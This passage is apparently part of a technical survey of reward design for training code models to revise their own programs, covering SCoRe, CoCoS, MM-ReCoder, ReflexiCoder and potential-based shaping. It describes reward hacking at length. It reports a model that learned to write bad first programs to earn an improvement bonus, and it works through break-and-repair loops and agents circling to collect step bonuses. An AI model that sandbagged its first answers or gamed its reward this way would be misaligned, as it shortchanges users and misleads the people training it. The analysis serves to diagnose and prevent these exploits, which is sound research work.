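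Another option is to put gains and losses on separate scales. The benchmark score in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing a net gain by the number of tests still to fix and a net loss by the number that passed at the start. In the example with 95 passing tests and 5 failing ones, fixing all 5 scores 1 and breaking 20 scores −0.21. An edit with those two possible outcomes therefore has a positive expected score if its chance of success is above about 17%, instead of 80%. Because the score uses the net count, fixing 5 tests and breaking 5 others still scores the same as doing nothing. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring new features and regressions separately. It reports that over long projects, agents kept adding features at a steady rate while their protection against regressions stopped improving.

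Some reluctance to edit is desirable. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on agents that cause unwanted side effects, deliberately sets the penalty for inaction to zero. Current coding agents often edit code when no change is needed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 issues that the developers' fix had already resolved, and the agents changed the code anyway in 35–65% of cases. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning causes this, because nearly all of its training tasks require a change.

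Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if nothing was wrong, raised the share of resolved issues that GPT-5.4 mini correctly left untouched from 60.5% to 88.5%. But on issues with an incomplete or incorrect fix, the share it wrongly left untouched also rose, from 77.3% to 93.6%. A trainer could instead mix resolved issues into the training tasks and keep the binary reward. An empty patch would then earn 1 on those issues and 0 on the rest, so the model would have to check whether each issue was already resolved. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only prompts, so it is not yet known whether this works.

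## What happens when the model writes its own baseline attempt?

A model that writes its own baseline attempt can earn a larger improvement reward by making that attempt worse. Suppose the model writes a program with score r₁, then a revision with score r₂, and its reward is r₂ − r₁. It earns 0 if both programs solve the problem, but 1 if the first is broken and the second is correct.

Several groups have seen models learn this, but other models with a similar incentive did not. The outcome depends on whether training applies the reward to the tokens of the first attempt and on how readily the model revises its work.

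### Why plain training stops revising

In two-attempt training, the model answers a task, is told to check its answer, and answers again. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used the hardest form of this, in which the second prompt contains no test results and says only that there might be an error. Without this training, revising lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 52.6% to 41.4%.

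Kumar and colleagues first rewarded only the second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. They attribute this to the reward, which does not favour revision. On the training problems, the model can earn the same reward by learning to revise well or by learning to write its best answer immediately and repeat it.

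Repetition is also self-reinforcing, because a model that rarely changes its answer produces few examples of a successful change to learn from. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that reason about images, where changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong were both rare.

SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, has two stages:

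1. The trainer rewards only the second attempt and penalizes the first for drifting from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. With the first attempt held in place, the model has to earn its reward through the second.
2. The trainer rewards each attempt for its own score and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second attempt's reward, with α = 10.

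Scores are binary, so in the second stage the second attempt receives a reward of 11 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a correct answer correct, 0 if it leaves a wrong answer wrong, and −10 if it makes a correct answer wrong.

For code, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The table gives percentages of those problems. "Supervised" means the model was trained to imitate examples that pair a wrong program with a correct one.

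| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Supervised | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

First attempts solved two fewer problems after SCoRe than before, which is too small a difference to suggest deliberate failure. On mathematics, first attempts improved from 52.6% to 60.0%, and second attempts reached 64.4%.

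The improvement bonus was tested only on mathematics, where removing it reduced the gain between attempts from 4.4 to 2.6 points, a difference of nine problems out of 500. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Removing the first stage reduced the gain to 2.2 points. Without the same test on code, it is unclear how much of the 12.2-point gain on HumanEval comes from rewarding improvement.

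### What the bonus does to the gradient

In SCoRe's second stage, the tokens of each attempt receive only that attempt's reward. For the second attempt, this is

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁

The term −αr₁ adds zero on average to the gradient on the second attempt, by the general rule for subtracted numbers, so the bonus multiplies that expected gradient by 1 + α, which is 11 here. The first attempt's tokens still have the weight r₁, so the bonus doesn't reward a worse first attempt. This is consistent with the unchanged 60.0% in the mathematics test.

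On average, then, the bonus makes second attempts count eleven times as much as first attempts, rather than rewarding improvement as such. It also weakens a second, milder drift penalty that Kumar and colleagues apply to both attempts, because the second attempt's reward is now eleven times larger relative to that penalty.

The subtraction may still help by reducing noise. When a model usually repeats itself, r₁ predicts r₂ well. Multiplying r₂ by 11 alone would give a repeated correct answer the same weight as a repair. Subtracting lowers the repeated answer's weight to 1 and leaves the repair's at 11, so each update concentrates on the rollouts where the result changed. Kumar and colleagues do not report a run with the multiplication alone, which would separate the two effects.

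The incentives change if later rewards flow back to earlier actions, as they do in much of reinforcement learning. The usual method multiplies a later reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1 and adds it to the earlier action's reward. The first attempt's tokens would then have the weight

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

The coefficient of r₁ is negative whenever γα is greater than 1, which with α = 10 means any discount γ above 0.1. At γ = 0.8 the weight is −7r₁ + 8.8r₂, so a first attempt that is correct and stays correct gets 1.8, while one that fails and is then repaired gets 8.8. Failing on purpose would give a higher weight on average if the model could repair its program more than about 20% of the time.

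Kumar and colleagues avoided this by setting γ to 0 in all their main experiments. They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which gives 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂. The coefficient of r₁ is still positive, so we would not expect the model to fail on purpose. In that run, the model went back to repeating its answers, as it had under plain training. They did not report a run with both a large α and a large γ, but reimplementing SCoRe with α = 10 and an ordinary discount would create a strong incentive to fail the first attempt.

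### CoCoS and small models

Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, and training collapsed. The first attempt's drift penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero.

Cho and colleagues think the cause was that the model hardly revises at all. When its second answer was wrong, that answer was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two answers are nearly identical, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing, while the reward pushes the second to change. Two further runs support this explanation. Training was stable without the penalty, and it was also stable with the penalty when they first taught the model, by imitation, to write different second answers. A small Llama model, which made no edits in 99% of the cases where its second answer was wrong, eventually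 collapsed even without the penalty. They attribute that collapse to binary rewards, which gave the model too little to learn from.

Their own method, CoCoS, drops the first-attempt penalty and scores each program by its pass rate. For two attempts, its reward is

(r₂ − r₁) + γr₁ = r₂ − (1 − γ)r₁

Here γ is a weight on the first score, not a discount on later reward. Cho and colleagues chose γ = 0.5, so the reward is r₂ − 0.5r₁. RLOO then applies this same reward to the tokens of both attempts.

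Cho and colleagues present the γ term as a way to protect the first attempt. It weakens the incentive to fail that attempt, but the coefficient of r₁ stays negative for every γ below 1. The table shows the reward for each outcome when scores are binary.

| First attempt, then second | r₂ alone | r₂ − r₁ | r₂ − 0.5r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
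| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Under both difference rewards, the model earns the most by failing first and then succeeding. When Cho and colleagues set γ to 0, the reward was the second score minus the first (r₂ − r₁), and training often increased it by lowering r₁. At γ = 1, the reward ignores the first score, and the model did not learn to correct itself. At γ = 2, the reward weights both scores equally, and training was unstable.

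At γ = 0.5, first attempts improved instead. The table gives the percentage of MBPP problems solved before and after CoCoS training.

| Model | First, before | Second, before | First, after | Second, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 10.2 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.4 | 11.0 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 16.6 | 20.2 | 48.2 | 60.4 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks because the "before" figures were measured after a round of supervised training on another dataset. Before that round, with three worked examples in the prompt, the models solved 43.8%, 27.6% and 46.4% of problems at the first attempt. For Qwen and DeepSeek, reinforcement learning mostly brought first attempts back to that level. Still, it did not make first attempts worse.

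### Why the first attempts held up

The most likely reason is that these models seldom repair a failed program. Let a be the chance that the second attempt is right when the first is right, and b the chance that it is right when the first is wrong. Under r₂ − 0.5r₁, the average reward is a − 0.5 after a correct first attempt and b after a wrong one. A correct first attempt therefore leads to a higher average reward as long as a − b is greater than 0.5.

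Before CoCoS training, Qwen broke none of its correct programs and repaired 1.2% of all problems, or about 1% of its failures. A correct first attempt would have earned about 0.5 on average, and a wrong one about 0.01. After training, Qwen kept 96% of its correct programs and repaired 20% of its failures, so the averages were 0.46 and 0.20. They were 0.48 and 0.25 for DeepSeek, and 0.48 and 0.08 for Llama. These figures treat scores as binary, although the training reward used pass rates. Correct first attempts still earned more at the end of training, but their advantage had shrunk as Qwen and DeepSeek got better at repairs. The advantage would reverse if a model could repair about half of its failures.

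The same calculation explains the run at γ = 0. When the reward is r₂ − r₁, a correct first attempt earns a − 1, which is at most 0, and a wrong one earns b, which is at least 0.

These averages come from problems the model found hard. On a problem it can already solve, a model that spoiled its first attempt could presumably repair it almost every time, and would earn nearly 1 instead of 0.5. To learn to do this, the model would first have to do it by chance during sampling, and a model that nearly always repeats itself seldom spoils a program and then fixes it. A stronger model that revises readily might learn this behavior under the same reward.

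Partial credit does not explain why the model didn't fail on purpose. Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen with binary scores instead of pass rates. First-attempt accuracy was the same with both rewards on MBPP (45.0%) and on ODEX, another set of Python problems (23.0%). On HumanEval, it was 29.3% with pass rates and 24.4% with binary scores, a difference of eight problems. If partial credit had prevented deliberate failure, first attempts should have been much worse with binary scores.

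Cho and colleagues did not train a model on single attempts alone, so the negative coefficient may still have kept first attempts from improving as much as they could have.

### A model that did learn to fail first

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the exploit. Its 7-billion-parameter model is given a picture of a chart and writes Python code to redraw it. The trainer runs the code and returns the resulting picture, or the error message if the code crashes, and the model revises its program. The score measures how well the chart type, layout, text and colours match the original.

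Tang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO under several rewards. In some runs, both attempts received the rollout's reward. In others, all eight rollouts in a group continued from one shared first attempt, and the update used only the revisions' tokens. The table shows the share of first programs that ran, the average scores out of 100, and how often the second program repeated the first.

| Reward | First program ran (%) | First score | Second score | Repeated (%) |
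|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score | 91.8 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9 |
| Second score, plus 0.1 if it beats the first | 64.5 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus half of the first score | 96.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6 |
| Second score, shared first attempt | 91.7 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 16.8 |
| Shared first attempt, then second score on full rollouts | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6 |

A bonus of 0.1 was enough to make the model write bad first programs. More than a third of them crashed. The second program beat the first on 87.5% of charts, compared with 3.4% without the bonus, so ranking the runs by improvement alone would put this one first in the table.

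The final programs were no worse with the bonus. The second score was 84.3 with it and 83.9 without it, so someone who looked only at final answers would have missed the problem. It harms users who take the first answer, and anyone who pays for a first attempt that the model has learned to do badly.

Adding half of the first score to the reward restored the first attempts, but the model went back to copying. Tang and colleagues explain that their model was poor at revision to begin with, so changing a program that already ran lowered its expected score.

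Even this reward leaves some incentive to do worse on the first attempt. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose both programs score 0.85. The reward is 0.85 + 0.425 = 1.275. If the model lowers its first score to 0.83, it loses 0.01 and gains the bonus of 0.1, for a total of 1.365. The bonus doesn't depend on the size of the improvement, so a tiny deliberate flaw in the first program is enough to earn it. The model seems not to have learned to do this, because it improved only 2.2% of its charts.

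### The exploit outside code

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model to hold or change its answer under criticism. The model answers a question, writes an argument against its own answer, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer. The reward is higher for some corrections of a wrong first answer, and they note that this creates a reason to answer badly at first. They report that this exploit occurred in their own code base but give no figures.

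The final version of the reward removes the advantage of failing first. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct judgement earns 0.4, and a correct final answer earns 1, or 2 if the first answer and the opposing answer were both wrong. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4. A model that deliberately gets the first answer wrong and then recovers also earns 2.4 if the opposing answer is wrong, but only 1.4 if it is right.

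In one variant, the first answer was worth only 0.5, and a correction the model made by itself earned an extra 0.3. The model could then earn 2.7 by failing and recovering, compared with 1.9 for being right throughout. After 150 updates, first-answer accuracy was 70.6% with this variant and 71.0% with the final reward, a difference of one question out of 327. As with CoCoS, the reward favored failing first, but the model did not learn to do so, at least in a single short run.

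Abbasloo and Cheng used three checks for reward hacking:

- They compared first-answer accuracy between methods after the same number of updates. It did not fall. Over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.3% before training, 54.1% after training for accuracy alone and 55.6% after their method.
- They measured how often the final answer simply repeated the opposing one. This happened in 39–42% of cases when the reward paid for a correct judgement, and in 69% when it paid only for the first answer.
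- They counted answers in an invalid format. Fewer than 2% were invalid, except for first answers when they trained another model, Gemma-2 9B, with SCoRe, where about 5% were.

Only the accuracy check tests directly for deliberate failure. As they acknowledge, a model that stubbornly refused every correction would pass all three.

They also retrained SCoRe on their own data, with α = 10. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% on Gemma. They describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which most likely means that each attempt received only its own reward. If the second attempt's reward had also been credited in full to the first, r₁ would have had a coefficient of −9, and this rise would be surprising. On Gemma, SCoRe's first-answer accuracy was still about 4 points below that of a model trained for accuracy alone, which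 is plausible because SCoRe holds first answers near the original model for half of its training.

The training tasks were questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, plus some that asked for the output of a short program. None involved writing a program. The results show that the exploit can arise outside code, but they don't establish how often a model trained to write programs would learn it.

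### Comparing the defences

Freezing the first attempts completely removes the model's incentive to make them worse, because it cannot change the score it has to beat. For *COBALT*, Chen and colleagues generated the earlier attempts before training began. *ScRPO* (2025) describes another version, which stores the model's wrong answers, asks it to try again, and, when it succeeds, rewards only the text in which it reflects on its mistake. Because every stored answer is wrong, the model gets no practice at this stage in leaving a correct answer unchanged.

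But stored attempts may not resemble the mistakes the model makes later. The supervised model in Kumar and colleagues' experiment repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of wrong programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, it made them worse on balance. Cho and colleagues also trained three models with frozen first attempts, using reinforcement learning. On MBPP, all three did worse at the second attempt than with CoCoS. Qwen, for example, reached 48.6% instead of 54.2%.

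Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by sharing a first attempt within each group. The current model writes a new one for each group, so the mistakes stay up to date, but the first attempt's tokens receive no reward. The model kept revising, and the best final score in their comparison came from training this way first and then on full rollouts.

SCoRe's penalty for drifting from the original model would do little against a real incentive to fail. Cho and colleagues describe it as protection against deliberate failure, but Kumar and colleagues introduced it to stop the model from repeating itself. Suppose the original model solves a problem half the time, the reward for the first attempt is −r₁, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence over the whole program. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of a correct program by e^(−1/β). With β = 0.25, the value that Kumar and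 colleagues used for code, the success rate would fall from 50% to about 2%. Keeping it at 45% would take β = 5, and a penalty that strong would also stop first attempts from improving much.

Sending none of the second attempt's reward back to the first attempt has fewer drawbacks. The trainer computes a separate advantage for each attempt and uses only r₁ for the first, as SCoRe does in its second stage. First attempts can then keep improving. The model gets no credit for a first attempt that makes a good revision easier, but it is also not rewarded for leaving something to fix. This protection disappears if the trainer adds the two rewards and gives the total to the whole rollout.

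If a single reward has to cover both attempts, the trainer can reward the first score enough to cancel the incentive to lower it. For a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), this means adding at least αr₁, which leaves no penalty on the first score. A fixed bonus for any improvement is harder to fix, as the example with scores of 0.85 and 0.83 shows.

Tracking first-attempt accuracy takes little effort and would have exposed the failure in Tang and colleagues' run immediately, though it does not prevent the exploit. The right comparison is with a model trained on single attempts for the same number of updates. Comparing with the untrained model can hide the problem, because training usually improves first attempts and a bad incentive may only slow that improvement.

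A fall in first-attempt accuracy doesn't prove that the model is failing deliberately, either. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen with frozen first attempts, its own first-attempt accuracy on ODEX dropped from 21.2% to 10.9%, even though first attempts never received any reward. The same parameters produce both attempts, so training one can damage the other. To distinguish this damage from deliberate failure, a trainer can check whether the model now needs a second attempt to solve problems it used to solve on the first. That evidence is only suggestive, because this Qwen model also recovered to 24.6% on its second attempt.

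## Can a model earn reward by breaking and repairing its code?

A model can earn reward by breaking and repairing its code if the trainer rewards improvements more than it penalizes regressions of the same size. Suppose a model revises a program three times, and each version is the baseline attempt for the next. If the four versions pass 60%, 100%, 60% and 100% of the tests, the last two revisions produce no net improvement, but a rule that rewards only improvements rewards the same repair twice.

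### Why signed differences cancel

Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the pass rates of successive programs. If each revision earns the change in pass rate, the total is

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last score minus the first. This is called a telescoping sum. In the example, the total is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.4, the same as for a single direct repair.

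If downgrades carry no penalty, the total is 0.8, and every further cycle of breaking and repairing adds another 0.4. If the penalty is λ times the size of the downgrade, a cycle that loses and regains d earns (1 − λ)d, which is positive for any λ below 1. A trainer who sets a low penalty to avoid discouraging edits therefore lets a model that can revise repeatedly gain reward by breaking and repairing its code.

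Penalizing every downgrade doesn't always stop a model from earning reward by breaking and repairing its code. The sign rule subtracts 1 for any downgrade, however large, so a model can break four tests at once and then earn more than it lost by repairing them two at a time. The table compares the rules, including "new best", which rewards a program only for the amount by which it beats the best score so far.

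| Successive pass rates | Signed differences | Upgrades only | Signs | New best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, 1.0, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The signed total still contains −s₀, so it doesn't remove the incentive to write a bad first program, which *MM-ReCoder* exposed.

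### The bicycle that rode in circles

This loophole is much older than language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward whenever it rode towards the goal.

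Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1, so a loop with equal numbers of each has a positive total reward. With no time limit, an agent earns more by looping forever than by reaching the goal. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, a step forward and a step back together give −2, the same as two ordinary steps without bonuses or penalties.

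### Potential-based shaping

The general form of this repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way to guide learning. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. For code, the state could be the current program together with the conversation so far, and the potential could be the program's pass rate.

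The theorem guarantees that the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward, whatever potential Φ is chosen. A misleading potential can still slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about how the environment works to use one safely.

The factor γ matters whenever the algorithm discounts. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a model repairs a program from 0.6 to 1.0, then breaks it again. Plain differences give 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.04, a small profit for ending where it began. With the factor included, the discounted total over n steps is

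γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

which depends only on the two ends and the number of steps. Without discounting (γ = 1), the formula becomes the signed difference. The theorem then also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that the end state's potential is zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the final potential matters even with discounting. In its example, an agent chooses between two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with zero reward for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time.

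If the potential is the pass rate, this condition requires the trainer to deduct sₙ when the model submits its last program. With γ = 1, the deduction lowers the total shaping reward from sₙ − s₀ to −s₀. All rollouts that start from the same program then receive the same total, and subtracting the group average removes it. So if the trainer scores each rollout as a whole, shaping that satisfies the theorem can't give a signal in a group where every rollout fails. Without the final deduction, the total is sₙ − s₀, so the model still can't earn extra reward by breaking and repairing its code. But it gets partial credit for its last program, which has the drawbacks of any pass-rate reward.

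Shaping can still help if each attempt gets credit only for the rewards that follow it. With a final reward R, the tokens of an attempt that starts from state s get R − Φ(s). Because the potential Φ(s) doesn't depend on the attempt, subtracting it changes the noise in the gradient but not the expected gradient. The potential works best if it predicts the final reward well. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of the state under the best policy. A pass rate is a poor substitute when a brute-force program passes more tests than a nearly correct one.

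The theorem also suggests a way to remove the incentive to write a bad first attempt. If the model writes the first program itself, the episode begins with no program, and the trainer can give that state a potential of zero. Writing the first program then earns s₀, which cancels the −s₀ from the later revisions.

### Paying only for a new best

Under the new-best rule, a revision earns the amount by which it beats the highest earlier score, or nothing if it scores lower. The total reward is the highest score minus the first score, s₀, so it cannot exceed 1 − s₀. Breaking and repairing a program earns nothing, because the repair only returns the program to a score it had already reached.

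But the rule doesn't penalize the model for making its program worse. In the last row of the table, the model earns the full 0.4 even though its final program passes only 60% of the tests. This is harmless if the trainer keeps the best program instead of the last, but in real use the hidden tests that identify the best program may not exist. Adding a reward for the final program removes the problem during training, because the model then loses that reward if it breaks a correct program.

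*COBALT*'s improvement term also compares each program with the best earlier one, but it subtracts any shortfall. For attempts scoring 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0, such a term would sum to 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 0, so breaking the code would lower the total by 0.4 even after a complete repair.

A related method, *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), limits how often an agent can collect a bonus. The agent learns to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in a grid world. It earns a bonus for a useful subtask, such as going to the red ball, but only once per episode. The limit is meant to prevent loops like the bicycle's. When the agent completes the whole task, ELLA subtracts all its bonuses, adjusted for discounting, so a successful episode earns the same as it would have without them. Failed episodes keep their bonuses because that is where the agent needs guidance.

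For code, this would mean rewarding each new best score, then subtracting those rewards if the last program passes every test. A rollout that rose from 0.6 to 1.0 and fell back to 0.6 would keep a reward of 0.4, while one that stopped at 1.0 would earn a final reward of 1.

### Bonuses that reward going on

Rewards for activity can prolong an episode even if the model never breaks anything. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting the bonus and completed the task only about 5% of the time, whereas a hand-designed reward led to 100% success. They point out that repeated step bonuses can favour longer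 episodes, and that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but may still change which route the agent prefers.

They also tried to detect such failures automatically by flagging any reward function whose average reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. This check can raise false alarms. In a test with three runs per setting, removing the check raised success on another key-and-door task from 71% to 100%, apparently because the check had prompted unnecessary changes to the reward. A similar check on code would also flag a model making real partial progress on hard problems.

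A small student project at Stanford in 2026 produced the same failure in program repair. The students trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to choose actions such as editing, running tests or stopping, while a frozen language model wrote the code. One version of the reward gave 1 for stopping with a program that passed the visible tests, plus small bonuses along the way, including 0.05 for each failing test repaired. It had no matching penalty for breaking a test. All five runs ended with no successes on 29 held-out problems, although four had earlier solved 80–90% of a ten-problem sample.

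The controller had mostly learned to keep going. It ran tests on 31% of steps and its episodes lasted 14.5 steps, compared with 8% and 5.2 steps for a version that was penalized for using compute instead of being given bonuses. It chose to stop on only 4% of steps, even though it could collect the main reward only by stopping. The students had already limited the bonus for running tests to once per edit, but the other bonuses remained. Because they changed eight bonuses at once, they couldn't isolate the effect of the unpunished downgrades.

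### The ReflexiCoder reward

In *ReflexiCoder*, the model writes a program, comments on it, and writes a new version, without seeing test results. It may write up to five programs. The trainer then runs them all and computes one reward for the sequence.

For n revisions with pass rates s₀ to sₙ, a well-formed answer earns

1 + P · (0.5T + E)

and a malformed one earns 0. P equals 1 for up to five revisions and then shrinks, so it affects only answers that exceed the limit in the prompt. T is the trajectory reward:

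T = (1 if the last program passes every test, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · Σ wₜmₜ

The weights wₜ add up to 1, and each is about 22% larger than the one before. The improvement signal mₜ depends on what revision t does to the pass rate:

- if it rises by Δ, the signal is tanh(10Δ), which is 0.76 for a rise of 0.1 and almost 1 for a rise of 0.3
- if it falls by Δ, the signal is −tanh(10Δ)
- if it stays at 1, the signal is 0.05
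- if it stays at the same value below 1, the signal is −1

The efficiency reward E favours large gains in few revisions:

E = (1 if the last program passes every test, otherwise 0) / n + (sₙ − s₀) / max(1, n − 1)

These formulas make it possible to calculate what a detour earns.

| Successive pass rates | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 2.51 |
| 1.0, 0, 1.0 | 2.02 |
| 0, 1.0 | 3.75 |
| 0.6, 1.0 | 3.15 |
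| 0.6, 1.0, 0.6, 1.0 | 2.12 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.6, 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.6 | 1.02 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.15 |

A model that can reach a correct program in one revision earns more by stopping there than by continuing. Stopping earns at least 2.5 + (1 − s₀), while any longer sequence from the same first program earns at most 2.25 + (1 − s₀). The improvement signal is a weighted average, so the rewards for extra upgrades don't add up, and the efficiency reward shrinks with every revision.

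If the model can't solve the problem, however, it can earn more reward by breaking and repairing its program than by leaving it alone. Leaving a program at a score of 0.6 earns 0.75, but breaking it completely and restoring it earns 1.02, and restoring it in three stages earns 1.15. This happens because the penalty for an unchanged score is as large as the penalty for breaking the program completely. For the same reason, making one test in twenty fail earns more than leaving the program alone. A group in which no rollout succeeds would therefore train the model towards pointless changes, and GRPO would magnify these small differences in reward.

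A model can also earn more reward by starting with a bad program. *ReflexiCoder* states that the best reward goes to a correct first program followed by one brief improvement, but that sequence earns 2.51, while a total failure followed by a repair earns 3.75. Even a first program that passes 90% of the tests earns 2.79 if the next one is correct. GRPO applies the reward to every token, including those of the first program. A model that could solve the problem immediately would earn more by failing first if its chance of then repairing the program were above about 59%. That may not be hard, since a bug the model planted should be easier to remove than an unknown one.

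### What the trained model did

The developers trained Qwen3-8B on about 16,800 programming problems. They tested it with and without the prompt that asks for revisions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained, no revision prompt | Trained, with revision prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.02 | 94.51 | 95.73 |
| MBPP | 70.20 | 81.80 | 82.00 |
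| BigCodeBench | 32.63 | 35.00 | 36.84 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.75 | 52.21 | 54.12 |
| CodeForces | 23.70 | 37.34 | 37.68 |

The model did not learn to loop. With the revision prompt, it revised exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems, as the efficiency reward would encourage. Its answers also became shorter, averaging 2,215 tokens on HumanEval, down from 4,170 before training. Loops on unsolvable problems would be more likely on the two contest benchmarks, but *ReflexiCoder* gives no revision counts for those.

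These results can't show whether the model learned to write a failing program first, because they don't include the accuracy of the first program with the revision prompt. The scores with that prompt count only the last program, and the scores without it come from a different mode of answering.

The developers also removed parts of the reward one at a time.

| Reward | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeForces |
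|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.51 | 35.00 | 52.21 | 37.34 |
| Without the format requirement | 84.75 | 32.02 | 39.07 | 24.81 |
| Without the penalty for many revisions | 92.68 | 33.68 | 52.09 | 35.84 |
| Without the efficiency reward | 91.46 | 33.42 | 42.41 | 29.92 |
| Without the improvement signal | 93.29 | 34.74 | 39.19 | 34.10 |

Removing the improvement signal lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 13 points, almost to its level before training. It lowered the CodeForces score by only 3 points and the other two scores by about 1 point or less. This uneven effect is hard to explain, and the developers report no repeat runs. The signal can change the total reward by at most 0.25 in either direction. The efficiency reward still contained sₙ − s₀, so this version still rewarded improvement, and the experiment doesn't compare training with and without a relative-improvement reward.

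The full method scored an average of 5.2 points higher than ordinary pass-or-fail training on three harder benchmarks. This is a closer comparison, but the full method also changed the answer format and added the efficiency reward.

The method worked poorly on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters. That model learned the required format better than any larger model, but its trajectory reward fell early in training and stayed negative. A well-formed answer earns a reward of 1 even if its code never works, so the model could collect a steady reward without learning to repair anything. Models with at least 4 billion parameters reached and kept a positive trajectory reward.

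## How should a gain in speed be turned into a reward?

Speed rewards have worked best when they are capped and only correct programs can earn them. Using the raw speedup as the reward works less well, because one very fast program can make the differences among the others negligible. Adding running time to a pass-or-fail reward also achieves little, partly because ordinary tests finish too quickly to time accurately.

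The reward needs to compare speeds in some way, because a binary reward can improve correctness without improving speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on contest problems with a binary reward. Between updates 1,000 and 10,000, the share of correct programs on the test problems rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, but the share that were correct and ranked in the fastest half of human solutions fell from 22.2% to 21.1%.

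### One group under five rules

Suppose the baseline attempt takes 10 seconds and a group has five correct rollouts, which take 10, 8, 5, 2.5 and 0.5 seconds. The last one is an outlier with a speedup of 20. Five rules could score this group:

- The raw ratio is the speedup itself.
- The clipped logarithm is log₂ of the speedup, limited to between −0.5 and 4.
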